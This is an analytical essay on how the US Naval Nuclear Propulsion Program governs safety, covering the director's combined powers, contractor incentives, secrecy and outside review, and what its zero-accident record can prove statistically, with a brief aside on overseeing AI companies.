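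One objection to making everyone on a project responsible for safety is that nobody who judges its safety is independent of it. NASA's review team devised a scale of independence from 0, for a project manager's own checkers, to 5, for auditors who are paid by one outside organisation and report to another. The team placed the head of the Naval Reactors safety section at 2. That person reports to the director, who is also responsible for delivering the reactors. After the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, Admiral Frank Bowman, then the director, explained his organisation to a House committee. According to SpaceNews, Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, concluded that responsibility for safety has to start at the top, but also that "independent oversight has an important role to play".

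The Program replies that its safety section can already speak independently because it has no budget or schedule of its own to protect. Naval Reactors also manages its own reactor projects, so an outside programme manager cannot sacrifice safety to meet a deadline. Rickover told his engineers to leave cost and schedule out of their technical recommendations and let him weigh those himself. NASA observed that more independent reviewers often know less about the subject, which is a practical argument for keeping reviewers close to the work.

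This is a good safeguard against a project officer overruling the engineers to save time. It does not help much if the director is in a hurry or wrong, because the director settles every unresolved dispute. An eight-year term gives the director some protection from outside pressure but does not prevent honest mistakes. NASA's own team admired Naval Reactors but still advised NASA to strengthen its independent safety organisations.

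The Program does give people a veto in one dangerous situation, when a shipyard tests a new reactor plant. Representatives of the yard, the field office, the ship's crew and the laboratory that designed the plant form a joint group, which must unanimously approve the test documents and results. The people who monitor the plant for these organisations can also stop the operation if it looks unsafe. Waiting for the director to settle an argument is not reasonable when a reactor is already running, though it may be for a letter about a seal.

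### Training on other organisations' accidents

Because the Program reports no reactor accidents of its own, its staff study accidents elsewhere, including the civilian ones at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and one that killed three men at SL-1, a small US Army reactor. They also study the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers at the company that made the booster had argued against launching, but their managers overruled them.

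Knolls has run a seminar on *Challenger* since 1996. On 15 May 2003 the NASA team and 15 of the agency's senior managers attended the 143rd session, which lasted three hours. By then, more than 5,000 people in the Program had taken the course. A materials expert from the laboratory explained how the seals failed and reviewed the events and decisions that led to the launch, and the laboratory's general manager then led a discussion. The main lesson was that managers have to seek out minority opinions rather than wait to hear them. NASA had lost *Columbia* three and a half months earlier, and Bowman and the general manager both told the visitors that they had not changed the seminar in response. NASA admitted that it had no compulsory, repeated training in safety-critical decisions for all its project managers and staff.

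*Challenger* is a sensible choice, since the accident had as much to do with how managers treated an objection as with the seal itself. However, attendance figures do not measure whether attendees became more willing to object or their managers more willing to listen.

### Whether engineers really can disagree

Bowman said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions before an important decision. If nobody disagrees, managers are officially supposed to make sure that someone examines the question critically anyway. Rickover wanted his staff to be able to argue forcefully for views they did not hold, and to do it in writing, because weak arguments are easier to spot on paper.

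Most of this account comes from the Program itself. Storm Kauffman, the head of Naval Reactors' safety section, verified NASA's description. The NASA team had a few meetings with Naval Reactors and attended the seminar. Its report gives no figures for how often engineers wrote dissents or how often a dissent changed the decision, but it says most issues never needed to go to the top. That could mean engineers are good at settling their differences, or that they are reluctant to argue in front of an admiral.

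Praise from the DNFSB, the federal board that oversees safety at the nation's nuclear weapons plants, is weaker evidence than it seems. In September 2003 the board told Bowman that the Program had clearly demonstrated its commitment to protecting the public (DNFSB 2003), but it was citing reports that the Program had sent it and the results of the exchange with NASA.

The best evidence is in Duncan's history. Some meetings in Rickover's office were so stormy that people could hear them down the corridor. Rickover could change his mind, though it might take a long struggle, and he would support an engineer whose judgement he had learned to trust even when the outcome was uncertain. This too is an official history, but it includes plenty of unflattering material. According to its foreword, Rickover used fear as a tool, his subordinates soon learned that there was "only one ultimate authority",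 and those who did not were likely to lose their jobs.

Both descriptions may be true. An engineer with good evidence could argue with Rickover about technical questions but could not challenge his authority. That would be enough to catch many technical errors, but it would be less useful against mistakes in Rickover's own judgement. The need for evidence also probably silenced some people who had doubts they could not yet prove. The *Challenger* engineers were in much the same position, since they had reason to fear the cold but no conclusive data.

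Later directors may have been easier to contradict, and Bowman's remarks suggest that he at least wanted to be. Because the office habitually writes everything down, a reviewer with the right security clearance could check by reading a few years of letters, counting the dissents, and seeing what happened to the decisions and to the engineers who objected.

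## Authority over the companies that do the work

The laboratories and shipyards can argue with a letter from headquarters, but in the end they have to carry it out, partly because Naval Reactors has the expertise and partly because four roles give it authority over them. As regulator, it sets and enforces the safety rules. As technical authority, it sets technical requirements and approves or refuses any departure from them. As customer, it pays for much of the work, and as programme manager, it is responsible for delivering working propulsion plants.

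Naval Reactors combines jobs that usually belong to different organisations. With an airliner, for instance, the manufacturer manages the project, an airline buys the plane and a government agency certifies the design. If a new valve seal failed in a submarine, Naval Reactors would have approved the material, written the rule for replacing it and paid for the design work, and it would also have to explain the failure to the Navy.

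### The order and the statutes

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, as Rickover left. The text (Reagan Library, 1982) covers all four of these powers, though it does not sort the director's responsibilities into them.

| Power | What the office does with it | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets and enforces standards for reactor safety and radiation | Sections 5(c) and 8(a) of the order |
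| Technical authority | Approves designs, procedures and departures from them | Sections 5(b) and 7(a) |
| Customer | Pays the laboratories and controls the purchase of reactor components | Sections 5(b), 5(e), 7(a) and 8(b), through contracts |
| Programme manager | Runs the Program from research to disposal | Sections 5(e) and 8(b) |

The order tells the secretaries of energy and the navy to assign these responsibilities to the director. It does not create fines or other penalties for companies. The government owns the laboratories, so the order can put them under the director's "direct supervision". A private shipyard must comply because it has a contract to build government ships and needs Naval Reactors' authorisation for nuclear work. Neither condition would give an overseer power over an AI company that sells mainly to the public.

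Congress later put the arrangement into law. Section 2406 of Title 50 of the US Code (OpenJurist, *50 USC 2406*) makes the director a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration as well, and preserves all the director's responsibilities under the order. Section 2511 of the same title kept the order in force until Congress changed it. Congress repealed section 2511 on 18 December 2025 but enacted a similar provision as section 6102 of Title 10, so a president still cannot abolish the arrangement by signing another order.

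### The director's term and access

The director serves for eight years, which NASA described as the longest fixed term in the US military. A director can outlast the president who approved the appointment. The secretaries of the navy and energy can end the term early only if both agree. This protects a director who has angered one of them, but offers much less protection from a president, who chooses both.

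Not every director serves eight years. The Department of Energy handbook lists Frank Bowman from 1996 to 2004 and Kirkland Donald from 2004 to 2012, but John Richardson only from 2012 to 2015. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion.

The director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations in the Navy and through the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration in the Department of Energy. But the director may also take a nuclear propulsion matter directly to the secretary of the navy or the secretary of energy, a right Bowman (2000) pointed out to senators in *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman*. If a senior admiral wants a submarine at sea before the director thinks its reactor is ready, the admiral cannot stop the director from taking the disagreement to the secretary of the navy.

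The order also lets the director question any government employee who supervises, operates or maintains a naval reactor, without going through that person's superiors, and gives the director a say in who gets those jobs. On the Navy side, these rights cover only government personnel, so the order does not let the director choose a private shipyard's managers.

### How the contracts support the orders

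In 2003 the prime contractors, which ran the laboratories and bought the major components, had cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts with no bonuses. The government reimbursed the cost of the work and paid a fee that both sides had agreed on in advance.

Suppose a laboratory expects a year's work to cost $100 million and will receive a fee of $5 million. Its manager could save $2 million by leaving out some tests. Under this contract, the government would keep the savings and the company would still earn $5 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $105 million, the company would keep the $2 million. A bonus for finishing by June would give it a reason to skip the tests even if they cost nothing.

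Naval Reactors' deputy director argued in 2003 that the contractors' fixed fee gave them no financial reason to cut corners, and that the prospect of renewal gave them a reason to serve the government well over many years. This is mostly convincing, but a company that hopes for renewal also has a reason to hide an embarrassing mistake. A fixed fee does not reward thrift either, so this kind of contract works better when the government has engineers who can tell whether $100 million of work is necessary.

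The arrangement did not extend to everyone in the Program. NASA found that the main component suppliers typically had fixed-price contracts, under which a company can profit by doing less. To prevent this, Naval Reactors relied on inspection and on the suppliers' dependence on its orders. Many of them were "basically captive contractors", since naval reactors accounted for a significant part of what they made. Such a supplier could lose a significant part of its business if it lost the Program's trust. However, if nobody else can make the part, the Program also depends on the supplier, and a threat to buy elsewhere is not very credible.

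Shipbuilding contracts included rewards and penalties for cost and schedule. Naval Reactors does not control the money for the whole ship. According to NAVSEA, the Supervisors of Shipbuilding authorise more than $14 billion a year in progress payments to private yards. Naval Reactors therefore has the most power as a customer at the laboratories, and relies more on its other powers at the yards.

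### Who can stop a job

The office exercises much of its control before work begins. Naval Reactors' *United States Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, a set of slides from 2003, lists headquarters approval for "almost every design detail and procedure". A shipyard that wants to depart from a requirement generally needs written permission, and usually doesn't get it. If the requirement proves too narrow, headquarters prefers to rewrite it for everyone rather than grant an exception. By contrast, waivers let the *Gerald R. Ford* enter service without working weapons elevators.

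A new reactor also needs the director's personal approval before its crew may make it critical, which means starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The director decides after a headquarters team examines the crew.

Once work is under way, a field office representative can stop it if it is unsafe. A minor fault needs only a deficiency report. The order does not mention the power to stop work specifically, but it makes the director responsible for enforcing safety standards, and the representative acts for the director on site.

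If a representative sees the operators of a training reactor following an outdated procedure, and the mistake is dangerous, the representative can order them to shut the reactor down. The site's managers may disagree with the order, but they cannot restart the reactor while they dispute it. They must first explain to the director what happened and why their remedy is good enough, and the director must agree. They might only need to replace the outdated procedure, but if the operators had been careless in general, the site would need a broader programme of correction. A representative would not need to involve the director in a smaller stoppage, such as stopping a job because a worker had no protection against falling.

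Others can stop work too, including the shipyard's own test engineer during the tests of a new plant. Naval Reactors officials said in 2003, without giving figures, that their representatives very rarely had to step in because the sites usually stopped the work first. A site has good reason to act early, since an order from the field office is embarrassing and may lead to an interview with the director. The power to stop work is weaker further down the supply chain. Someone making a small valve for a subcontractor may have no representative nearby, and the office may find a fault only later.

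### One owner or a judge of its own work

Rickover argued for combining these powers so that someone would always be responsible for a failure. He thought that if nobody could name that person, "you have never had anyone really responsible". When the powers are divided and a pump breaks, the designer can blame the shipyard's installation, the shipyard can blame the drawings, and both can blame the crew. A regulator can truthfully say that it only checked the paperwork. The director of Naval Reactors cannot use any of these excuses, because the office approved the design, oversaw the installation and trained the crew.

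A single owner is also less likely to lose information between organisations. When a part wears out at sea, the headquarters that receives the report can change the specification for the next ship. The contractors also remain responsible, and the office expects them to work as if it were not there.

The objection is that Naval Reactors judges the safety of ships that it helps buy and wants to succeed. An official who has promised a reactor by a certain date may find it easier to believe that a doubtful weld is acceptable. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s largely because the commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, but Naval Reactors kept its combined powers.

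Both sides can cite the land prototype for *Nautilus*. The reactor had so many interlocks (devices that automatically prevent a machine from running in unsafe conditions) that it stayed shut down, so Rickover disabled some of them. A regulator with no submarine to deliver might have insisted on keeping them all, and the engineers would have learned little from a reactor that did not run. But Rickover was deciding which protections to remove when he was also the person who most needed the reactor to work. He seems to have chosen well, but that does not prove that nobody else should have checked his decision.

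In 2003 the office's deputy director acknowledged that it faced pressure over cost and output, and said that there was always a balance between productivity and safety. An outside regulator would not remove the need for such trade-offs, because safety requirements can also conflict with each other. A reactor that shuts itself down at the slightest irregularity is safer as a reactor, but it may leave a submerged submarine without the power to reach the surface. Whoever weighs the two risks needs to understand both the reactor and the ship. This is a good argument for giving the decision to an expert owner, though another expert could still review it.

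### Rickover and General Dynamics

General Dynamics owned Electric Boat, one of the two yards that built nuclear submarines, so Rickover could not easily do without the company. In March 1981 Vice Admiral Earl Fowler, the head of NAVSEA, told Congress that faulty welds and inferior steel had significantly delayed the yard's submarines and raised their cost. According to a Congressional Research Service (1985) briefing, he called the standard of work "shocking". Five days later the navy secretary, John Lehman, announced that the Navy would award three of the four attack submarine contracts then on offer to Newport News without competition.

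Lehman, not Rickover, made that decision. The penalty was severe, but the Navy could not replace Electric Boat. The company already had 21 submarines under construction, and the only other yard was the one that got the new orders. The episode is little evidence of how well Naval Reactors policed its own part of the ships, since other Navy offices were responsible for everything outside the propulsion plant. It does show that even a customer with inspectors on site can discover bad work late and then have few alternatives.

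Rickover also accused General Dynamics of trying to cheat the government. Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep* reported that by 1985 five congressional committees, the Navy, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were looking into allegations against the company. One allegation was that it had taken hundreds of millions of dollars from the government through cost overruns.

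Meanwhile, Rickover had been taking the company's gifts. In June 1985 Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover* described a 32-page Navy report that listed $68,703 worth of them, including diamond earrings and a jade pendant, together worth $1,125, and $1,871 for cleaning his suits. Rickover had demanded some of the gifts. If he preferred a General Dynamics employee's tie clasp to his own cheap one, he would reach over and swap them, even if the employee's was gold. Lehman at first dismissed the gifts as "little trinkets", but in May 1985 he placed a letter of censure in Rickover's record.

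The gifts did not buy Rickover's friendship. When Diane Sawyer interviewed him for *60 Minutes*, she remarked that the company seemed to have wasted its money. The gifts he accepted over 16 years averaged about $4,300 a year, which is trivial compared with the price of a submarine. This is fair evidence against the crudest form of the objection, that a contractor will buy an overseer who works closely with it for long enough.

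However, his attacks on the company do not prove that the gifts had no effect on smaller decisions, such as how quickly to deal with a late drawing. There was also the opposite danger, that an official with more powers over a company can demand more from it. Company executives regarded the favours as part of the cost of keeping Rickover happy, according to *Time*. A company would find it hard to refuse a man whose office could stop its work and reject its designs.

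The affair also exposed a weakness in Rickover's system of reports. The field offices watched the contractors and the engineers watched each other, but all of them ultimately reported to Rickover. The Navy did not censure him until more than three years after he retired. Nothing in the affair suggests that it made any reactor less safe. But it supports the objection on an important point, that an office where one person has the final say needs somebody outside it to watch that person.

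### What changed after Rickover left

The stated purpose of the 1982 order was "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the Program. But it put in writing arrangements that had depended heavily on Rickover. His successors have a fixed term and a list of powers that they do not have to win for themselves. Because a new director arrives every eight years or so, a bad habit or a mistaken technical belief is also less likely to last for three decades.

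Reagan's order kept the four powers in one office. He signed it three years before the Navy's censure, and it contains no rule about gifts from contractors. It also does not require anyone outside the office to review the director's safety decisions, even though the civilian nuclear regulator does not license naval reactors. The two secretaries can dismiss a director they no longer trust, but they are unlikely to know enough about reactors to notice a technical mistake on their own.

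## Secrecy and outside checks

An outsider would have to see the work to catch a technical mistake by the director, who also sets the rules on who may see that work. Every site that works for the Program must follow the same classification guide and may not make its own exceptions.

### The layers of secrecy

Information about how the reactor core produces energy is Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. In a review of its own rules, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (1995) explained that such information is "born classified". A new calculation about a core is secret from the moment an engineer makes it until the Department of Energy releases it with the Pentagon's agreement. Readers must have a security clearance and a need to know, and the site must keep the document in a secure container and account for it.

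Other classified information about the ships is National Security Information, which comes under a presidential order. An official has to decide to classify it, and may do so only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Officials can also classify a collection of individually harmless facts, for instance if together they would reveal which ships are ready for sea. This rule makes military sense, but it could also withhold the collected facts someone would need to find a pattern in the Program's faults.

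The last layer is unclassified, but the public is still not allowed to see it. HII, which owns Newport News Shipbuilding, describes this layer in a 2025 memo to suppliers, *Safeguarding Unclassified Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information*. It includes information about the design, manufacture, testing, operation and repair of the propulsion plants and their support facilities on shore. A schedule for replacing a valve seal would probably count. Staff can keep these papers in an ordinary locked cabinet, but they need Naval Reactors' approval to show them to a foreign government.

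The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry, part of the government's register of such controlled information, begins its description of this layer with "Related to the safety of reactors". The description closely follows the 1982 order's list of the director's safety duties, so it probably makes the restriction sound broader than it is. The Program's stated policy is that information on public health, safety and the environment is unclassified and releasable, though it allows exceptions for topics that seem to be about safety but might reveal sensitive technology.

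### What the secrecy is for

In 1991 the deputy director gave GAO three reasons for the secrecy:

- It protects the Navy's technical advantage, because an enemy could exploit knowledge of what the ships can do.
- It preserves the ships' freedom to operate in foreign waters and ports.
- It makes it harder for other countries to build nuclear-powered ships.

Protecting a technical advantage and limiting proliferation are military reasons for secrecy, and neither makes a reactor less likely to fail. Access to foreign ports does involve safety. A host government might want to do its own analysis of a visiting reactor, but the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program argued that design information detailed enough for that would also help the host build a reactor. The Navy therefore offers foreign governments guarantees and a public safety record.

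Port access gives the Program a good reason to publish safety information, but also a motive to withhold bad news. One criterion in the 1995 review protected information whose release could impair the ships' ability to operate around the world, including their entry into foreign ports. Read literally, that could cover an embarrassing accident report. The policy of releasing safety information would favor publishing such a report, but outsiders cannot see what officials have withheld, so they cannot tell how officials apply the two rules.

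The United States has shared naval reactor technology with Britain since the late 1950s and will train Australian sailors to run the reactors of the submarines it plans to sell to Australia, according to the Department of Energy. British engineers may well notice faults, but they are the Program's partners and have no duty to report them to the American public.

### What the Program publishes

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program has published annual environmental reports since the 1960s. It also issues annual reports on radiation exposure and on workplace safety. Its *U.S. Navy Report of Environmental Monitoring in Sasebo, Yokosuka, and Nakagusuku Wan* (2026) covers three Japanese ports, including the home port of the only US aircraft carrier based abroad.

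*Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the previous year's releases of long-lived gamma radioactivity into all harbours totalled less than 0.002 curie. The top inch of soil on half an acre naturally contains more. The Navy also tested 1,306 sediment samples from harbours in the United States and Guam and found no cobalt-60, the main long-lived radioactive substance in the reactor plants' cooling water.

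The 0.002 curie figure leaves out carbon-14 and tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. Mueller and colleagues put carbon-14 at less than 100 curies a year and tritium at less than 200. Nearly all the tritium goes into the sea more than 12 miles from land, and both substances are far less harmful per curie than cobalt-60. Counting them separately is reasonable, but someone who reads only the summary could easily miss them.

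The reports on people's radiation exposure are also detailed. Mueller, Caskey and Tyson (2026) calculate in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* that the average person monitored at the laboratories and training sites received 0.005 rem in 2025, a thousandth of the federal annual limit. They also report what happened to all seven radiation injury claims that employees of these sites have ever filed. The only successful claim came from a worker who had a radioactive particle stuck in one ear for about nine days in 1955 and lost 65 per cent of the hearing in that ear.

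The Program has also given outside researchers its workers' radiation and medical records. The official handbook describes only studies that found no link between radiation and cancer, but Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that one study of a limited population found that leukaemia risk rose slightly with dose. This is modest evidence of openness, because the Program supplied data that could count against it and still reports the unwelcome result.

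Readers can learn much more from all this about what escaped from the plants than about how close they came to an accident. The number of radiological incidents cannot show whether performance has improved either, because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, the Program has repeatedly broadened the definition to include smaller faults.

### Who outside can look in

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian power reactors, has no authority over naval ones. Naval Reactors is also exempt from review by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the nuclear weapons plants. Yet Naval Reactors has often asked the NRC for its opinion. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, or the regulatory staff of the old Atomic Energy Commission, reviewed the early prototypes. By 1991 the NRC was reviewing major modifications and their safety analyses. The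 public could not read much of this material because many of the safety systems were classified.

In one of two cases GAO described, the NRC was concerned that a prototype did not meet certain limits on the radiation it might release in an accident, and Naval Reactors ordered changes to the plant. In the other, a prototype in Idaho did not strictly meet reactor siting rules, because the dose at the edge of the site would have exceeded the limit if 15 per cent of the reactor's fission products had escaped. The NRC accepted the site anyway because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were good enough.

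These reviews were useful, but Naval Reactors decided what to send and what to do with the answer. GAO wrote that it had acted on "certain comments" and did not give the number it had turned down. The environmental agencies have more power over a narrower subject:

| Outside body | What it examines | Can it compel a change? |
|---|---|---|
| NRC and its advisory committee | Reactor designs and modifications, when Naval Reactors asks | No |
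| Federal and state environmental agencies, at the laboratories and prototypes | Waste, air and water | Yes, under environmental law |
| The same agencies, in harbours | Radioactivity in water, sediment and marine life | No, they report what they find |
| GAO | Whatever Congress asks it to investigate | No, it reports to Congress |

New York's environmental agency inspected Knolls and its West Milton site 24 times between January 1988 and June 1990, sometimes without warning, and found nothing it had to report. In July 1990 Pennsylvania issued Bettis a notice of violation because old waste had polluted the groundwater. The state did not need Naval Reactors' consent to issue the notice, but no outside body had similar power over reactor design or operation.

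Outside checks on harbours have become less extensive. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to carry out detailed surveys, which agreed with the Navy's results, but the latest survey reports that Mueller and colleagues cite date from 2005. States still take samples, and in Washington State the health department does so jointly with the Puget Sound shipyard. The Navy also sends at least nine sediment samples a year from each harbour to a Department of Energy laboratory. This is a good check on the Navy's measurements, though the department is also one of Naval Reactors' two parent organisations.

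### GAO's test of the classification rules

Mike Synar, the congressman who requested the 1991 investigation, was worried about the Program's history of limited outside oversight as well as the allegations about Knolls. He asked, among other things, whether officials were classifying documents about problems just to avoid embarrassment.

GAO had full access to the records, and during the wider investigation it read thousands of classified documents and considered whether each was marked correctly. Its staff questioned the markings on 11 and took those documents to the Program's classification experts, who agreed that six contained nothing classified. The experts downgraded two of the other five to the category for documents that can be kept in an ordinary locked cabinet and left three unchanged.

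One of the questioned documents was an incident report about a large crane in Idaho. Nobody had secured it properly, and a high wind had pushed it 10 feet along its tracks. Another said that an employee at West Milton had got a mild electric shock from a vending machine.

GAO found no pattern of the Program hiding problems. It judged that none of the wrongly classified documents contained damaging information about safety, health or the environment, while several unclassified ones described asbestos problems, chemical spills and radioactive contamination. It concluded that the Program classified too much because it was so worried about foreign governments. This is convincing, though GAO was a little too lenient about the crane, since a large crane that can roll in the wind is a safety problem on any site.

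GAO's staff read the documents they needed for their work on safety and the environment, not a random sample, so GAO's figures cannot show how often the Program classified things wrongly. Those documents were probably the best place to look for concealed problems, so the result is fairly strong evidence that officials were not routinely concealing them. It is weaker evidence on how much they overclassified, because GAO let the Program's own experts decide the doubtful cases.

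GAO also believed that secrecy had contributed to public mistrust, especially around Knolls. A neighbour who asked for a classified incident report would have received the same refusal whether the incident involved a reactor or something as minor as a vending machine. The Program's caution undermined some of the public confidence that its annual reports were supposed to build.

### Reviews since 1991

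GAO's investigation, now 35 years old, covered the laboratories and the land prototypes but not the ships or the shipyards. Seven prototypes were running at the time, and only one is today. Mueller and colleagues still use it as their example of a review by another government agency. They also quote it to support Congress's decision in 2000 to exclude the Program's laboratory workers from a compensation scheme for people made ill by nuclear weapons work.

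Later reviews have been less independent or have asked different questions. Insiders carried out the 1995 classification review. Senior staff from the two laboratories, who averaged more than 25 years in the Program, went through a guide with more than 600 topics, and headquarters staff did the same. They proposed declassifying 21 topics, beyond the more than 250 already unclassified, and the director made the final decision. When another Department of Energy office questioned whether the Program's classification practices matched the department's, the Program investigated this itself and concluded that they did.

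NASA's 2003 study was a friendly exchange that involved only a few meetings. GAO published a new audit of Naval Reactors in May 2026, so auditors can evidently still get access if Congress wants to send them, but that audit covered the cost of cleaning up old sites. The office estimated its total liability at $6.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026).

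### Whether a secret programme can be a safe one

The argument that secrecy is compatible with safety depends on five premises:

1. Everyone who needs a piece of information to keep a reactor safe can get it.
2. The people who do the work report their faults and mistakes honestly.
3. Someone with enough knowledge and authority reads the reports and corrects the faults.
4. Officials do not use classification to hide failures.
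5. Outsiders can detect serious harm without seeing the designs.

The Program sends incident reports to other sites and insists on written answers, which is good evidence that information circulates and that somebody acts on it. GAO's findings support the premise about classification, at least for 1991. Outsiders can also detect some kinds of harm, because leaked cobalt-60 would show up in the harbour mud even if nobody admitted the leak. But mud samples can reveal a release only after it has happened, and a reactor with a weak protection system could run for years without releasing anything for them to detect.

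Honest reporting is therefore the most important premise and the hardest for an outsider to test. GAO could review only incidents that someone had written up, and its check on classification had the same limitation. The director can correct only the faults that reach headquarters, and the NRC can comment only on the analysis it receives.

Some evidence suggests that people reported honestly. GAO examined 16 incidents at Bettis in which workers might have taken in radioactive material. No worker had, but in five cases Naval Reactors had reviewed the external doses and raised them above the first estimate. It would have had little reason to do that if it were trying to look good.

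GAO also had a way to find out what the reports had left out. It wrote to the employees at Knolls and invited them to its Albany office in the evening or at weekends, away from their managers. One employee told GAO that an area at the laboratory was contaminated enough to need warning signs. GAO surveyed the area and found some contamination, but far below the level that required signs. The contamination had been higher before Knolls cleaned it up. GAO could check the employee's claim only because it was able to go and measure.

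Secrecy does not rule out such checks. GAO's *Better Oversight Needed For Safety And Health Activities At DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1982), which covered DOE's nuclear sites in general, judged that regulation by an outside agency would do most for independence and public confidence. It did not recommend this, partly because of classification and the difficulty of giving outsiders access to weapons plants. But the weapons plants now have an outside board, and the NRC has reviewed secret naval designs without disclosing them. A reviewer with a security clearance who read the headquarters letters for dissents could also select incident reports and question the people who wrote them, without any reactor drawings being made public.

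## What the safety record shows

Naval Reactors' main argument for its methods is that they have worked. According to the Department of Energy handbook, "there has never been a reactor accident", nor a release of radioactivity that harmed people's health or the environment. The handbook's record covers more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and 177 million miles at sea through December 2024. The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, a Navy profile of a sailor who retired in August 2025, gives more than 7,700 reactor-years from 273 reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) puts the distance at more than 179 million miles.

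Miles traveled are a poor measure of risk, because a reactor can also fail while the ship is tied to a pier. Reactor-years are more useful, but their value as evidence of safety depends on what counts as an accident and who would have noticed one.

### What counts as a reactor accident

In its 1991 investigation, GAO found no significant nuclear accidents at the land prototypes, counting an accident as significant only if it degraded the reactor's fuel. This definition is sensible because nearly all the dangerous material in a reactor is inside the fuel, so the worst consequences are impossible if the fuel stays intact.

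But the definition leaves out a lot, including a broken pipe if the operators restored cooling in time, the sinking of a submarine whose fuel survived, and ordinary industrial deaths. Mueller and colleagues report that two subcontractor workers have died in falls at the laboratories and training sites since 1970, the last in 1986.

The definition can also be very strict if read literally. In January 2012, staff at Britain's naval test reactor in Scotland detected low levels of radioactivity in its cooling water. The British government later blamed a microscopic breach in the metal around the fuel. Nobody was hurt, and most people would not call it an accident, but the fuel had degraded slightly. It isn't clear how Naval Reactors would classify a similar fault in one of its ships.

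The 1,700 incident reports that GAO read were only about 14 per cent of the prototypes' total, but they included every report about certain safety systems, every report of a possible risk to the environment, and every report written since January 1988. They also included all the reports since 1983 that Naval Reactors had rated slightly more significant than the rest. If anyone had reported fuel damage, that report would very probably have been among them.

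By then, the prototypes had accumulated only about 3 per cent of the Program's present total operating time. For the rest, mostly at sea, the public relies on the Navy's own statements and on measurements in harbours. As a further internal safeguard, the Program examines spent fuel in Idaho, so a crew that damaged its fuel and did not report it would have to worry that others might find the damage years later.

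### How much zero accidents can prove

Suppose the Program has reported every accident correctly, and each reactor has the same small chance, *p*, of an accident each year. The chance of getting through 7,700 reactor-years without one is then about e^(−7,700*p*).

If *p* were 1 in 1,000, the Program should have had seven or eight accidents by now, and the chance of having had none would be about 1 in 2,200, so the record rules out that rate fairly conclusively. If *p* were 1 in 2,600, the Program should have had about three accidents, and the chance of none would be 5 per cent. Statisticians call this rate the 95 per cent upper bound, which is roughly three divided by the number of trials, or 3/7,700 here. With about 96 reactors in operation, this rate would mean one accident every 27 years on average.

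The true accident rate may be far below the upper bound. At a rate of 1 in 11,000, the Program would have had an even chance of no accidents so far, and today's fleet would have an accident about once in 115 years. A rate of one in a million would also fit the record. Zero accidents is not enough evidence to distinguish between these rates, though they imply very different risks for people who live near naval bases.

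The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for civilian reactors is no more than one case of severe core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. The Program would need 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to show from accident counts alone, with the same 95 per cent confidence, that naval reactors meet this benchmark. The present fleet would take more than 230 years to accumulate the remaining reactor-years. Any belief that the reactors are already that safe must therefore also depend on engineering analysis, most of which is secret.

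The calculation also treats every reactor-year as equally risky, which is certainly wrong. NAVSEA counts 562 reactor cores of 33 designs. Decades of good service from an old design are only indirect evidence about a new one, such as the reactor for the Columbia-class submarine, whose core has to last more than 40 years. A reactor shut down in port for part of the year is also much less likely to have some kinds of accident than one at sea.

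But the average probably exaggerates today's risk, because the Program has improved its plants. In 1979 it decided to add or upgrade safety systems at the prototypes, and it expected to finish in 1991. There had been no accidents before the decision, so a manager who looked only at accidents would have seen no need for the work.

According to the handbook, the Program's record surpasses that of any other nuclear programme. The obvious comparison is with US commercial power reactors, which have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. Much of the core of one of them, at Three Mile Island, melted in 1979. If commercial and naval reactors were equally risky per reactor-year, the chance that a single accident would happen at a commercial plant rather than a naval one would be about 39 per cent. Some of the fuel also melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, an experimental power reactor near Detroit. If that accident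 is included, the chance that both would be commercial is about 15 per cent. The naval record is better, but the difference could easily be due to luck.

Naval and commercial reactors also have different jobs. GAO noted that the seven prototypes then running had less combined power than one typical commercial reactor and seldom ran at full power. A small reactor at low power produces much less heat after it shuts down, so its operators have more time to deal with a cooling problem. But naval reactors must withstand depth charges and change power whenever the ship changes speed, which commercial reactors don't have to do.

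### The losses of *Thresher* and *Scorpion*

The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines. USS *Thresher* sank off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard, and USS *Scorpion* sank south-west of the Azores on 22 May 1968, killing all 99. Both reactors are still on the seabed, under more than 8,000 feet of water.

The Navy has tested the water, sediment and marine life around the wrecks several times, most recently in 1998. Mueller and colleagues report that none of the samples showed any release from the fuel. The sediment contained some cobalt-60 from the cooling water, but the highest reading was less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity. Neither loss was a reactor accident by GAO's definition.

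*Thresher* is still a difficult case. The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a seawater pipe had probably failed in the engine room during a deep dive, and that spray from it had disabled electrical equipment and led the reactor to shut down. Without propulsion the submarine could not drive itself upwards, and it failed to blow enough water out of its ballast tanks to rise. Bruce Rule, a Navy acoustic analyst who gave evidence to the inquiry, later argued from the sound recordings that an electrical fault had shut down the reactor before any flooding.

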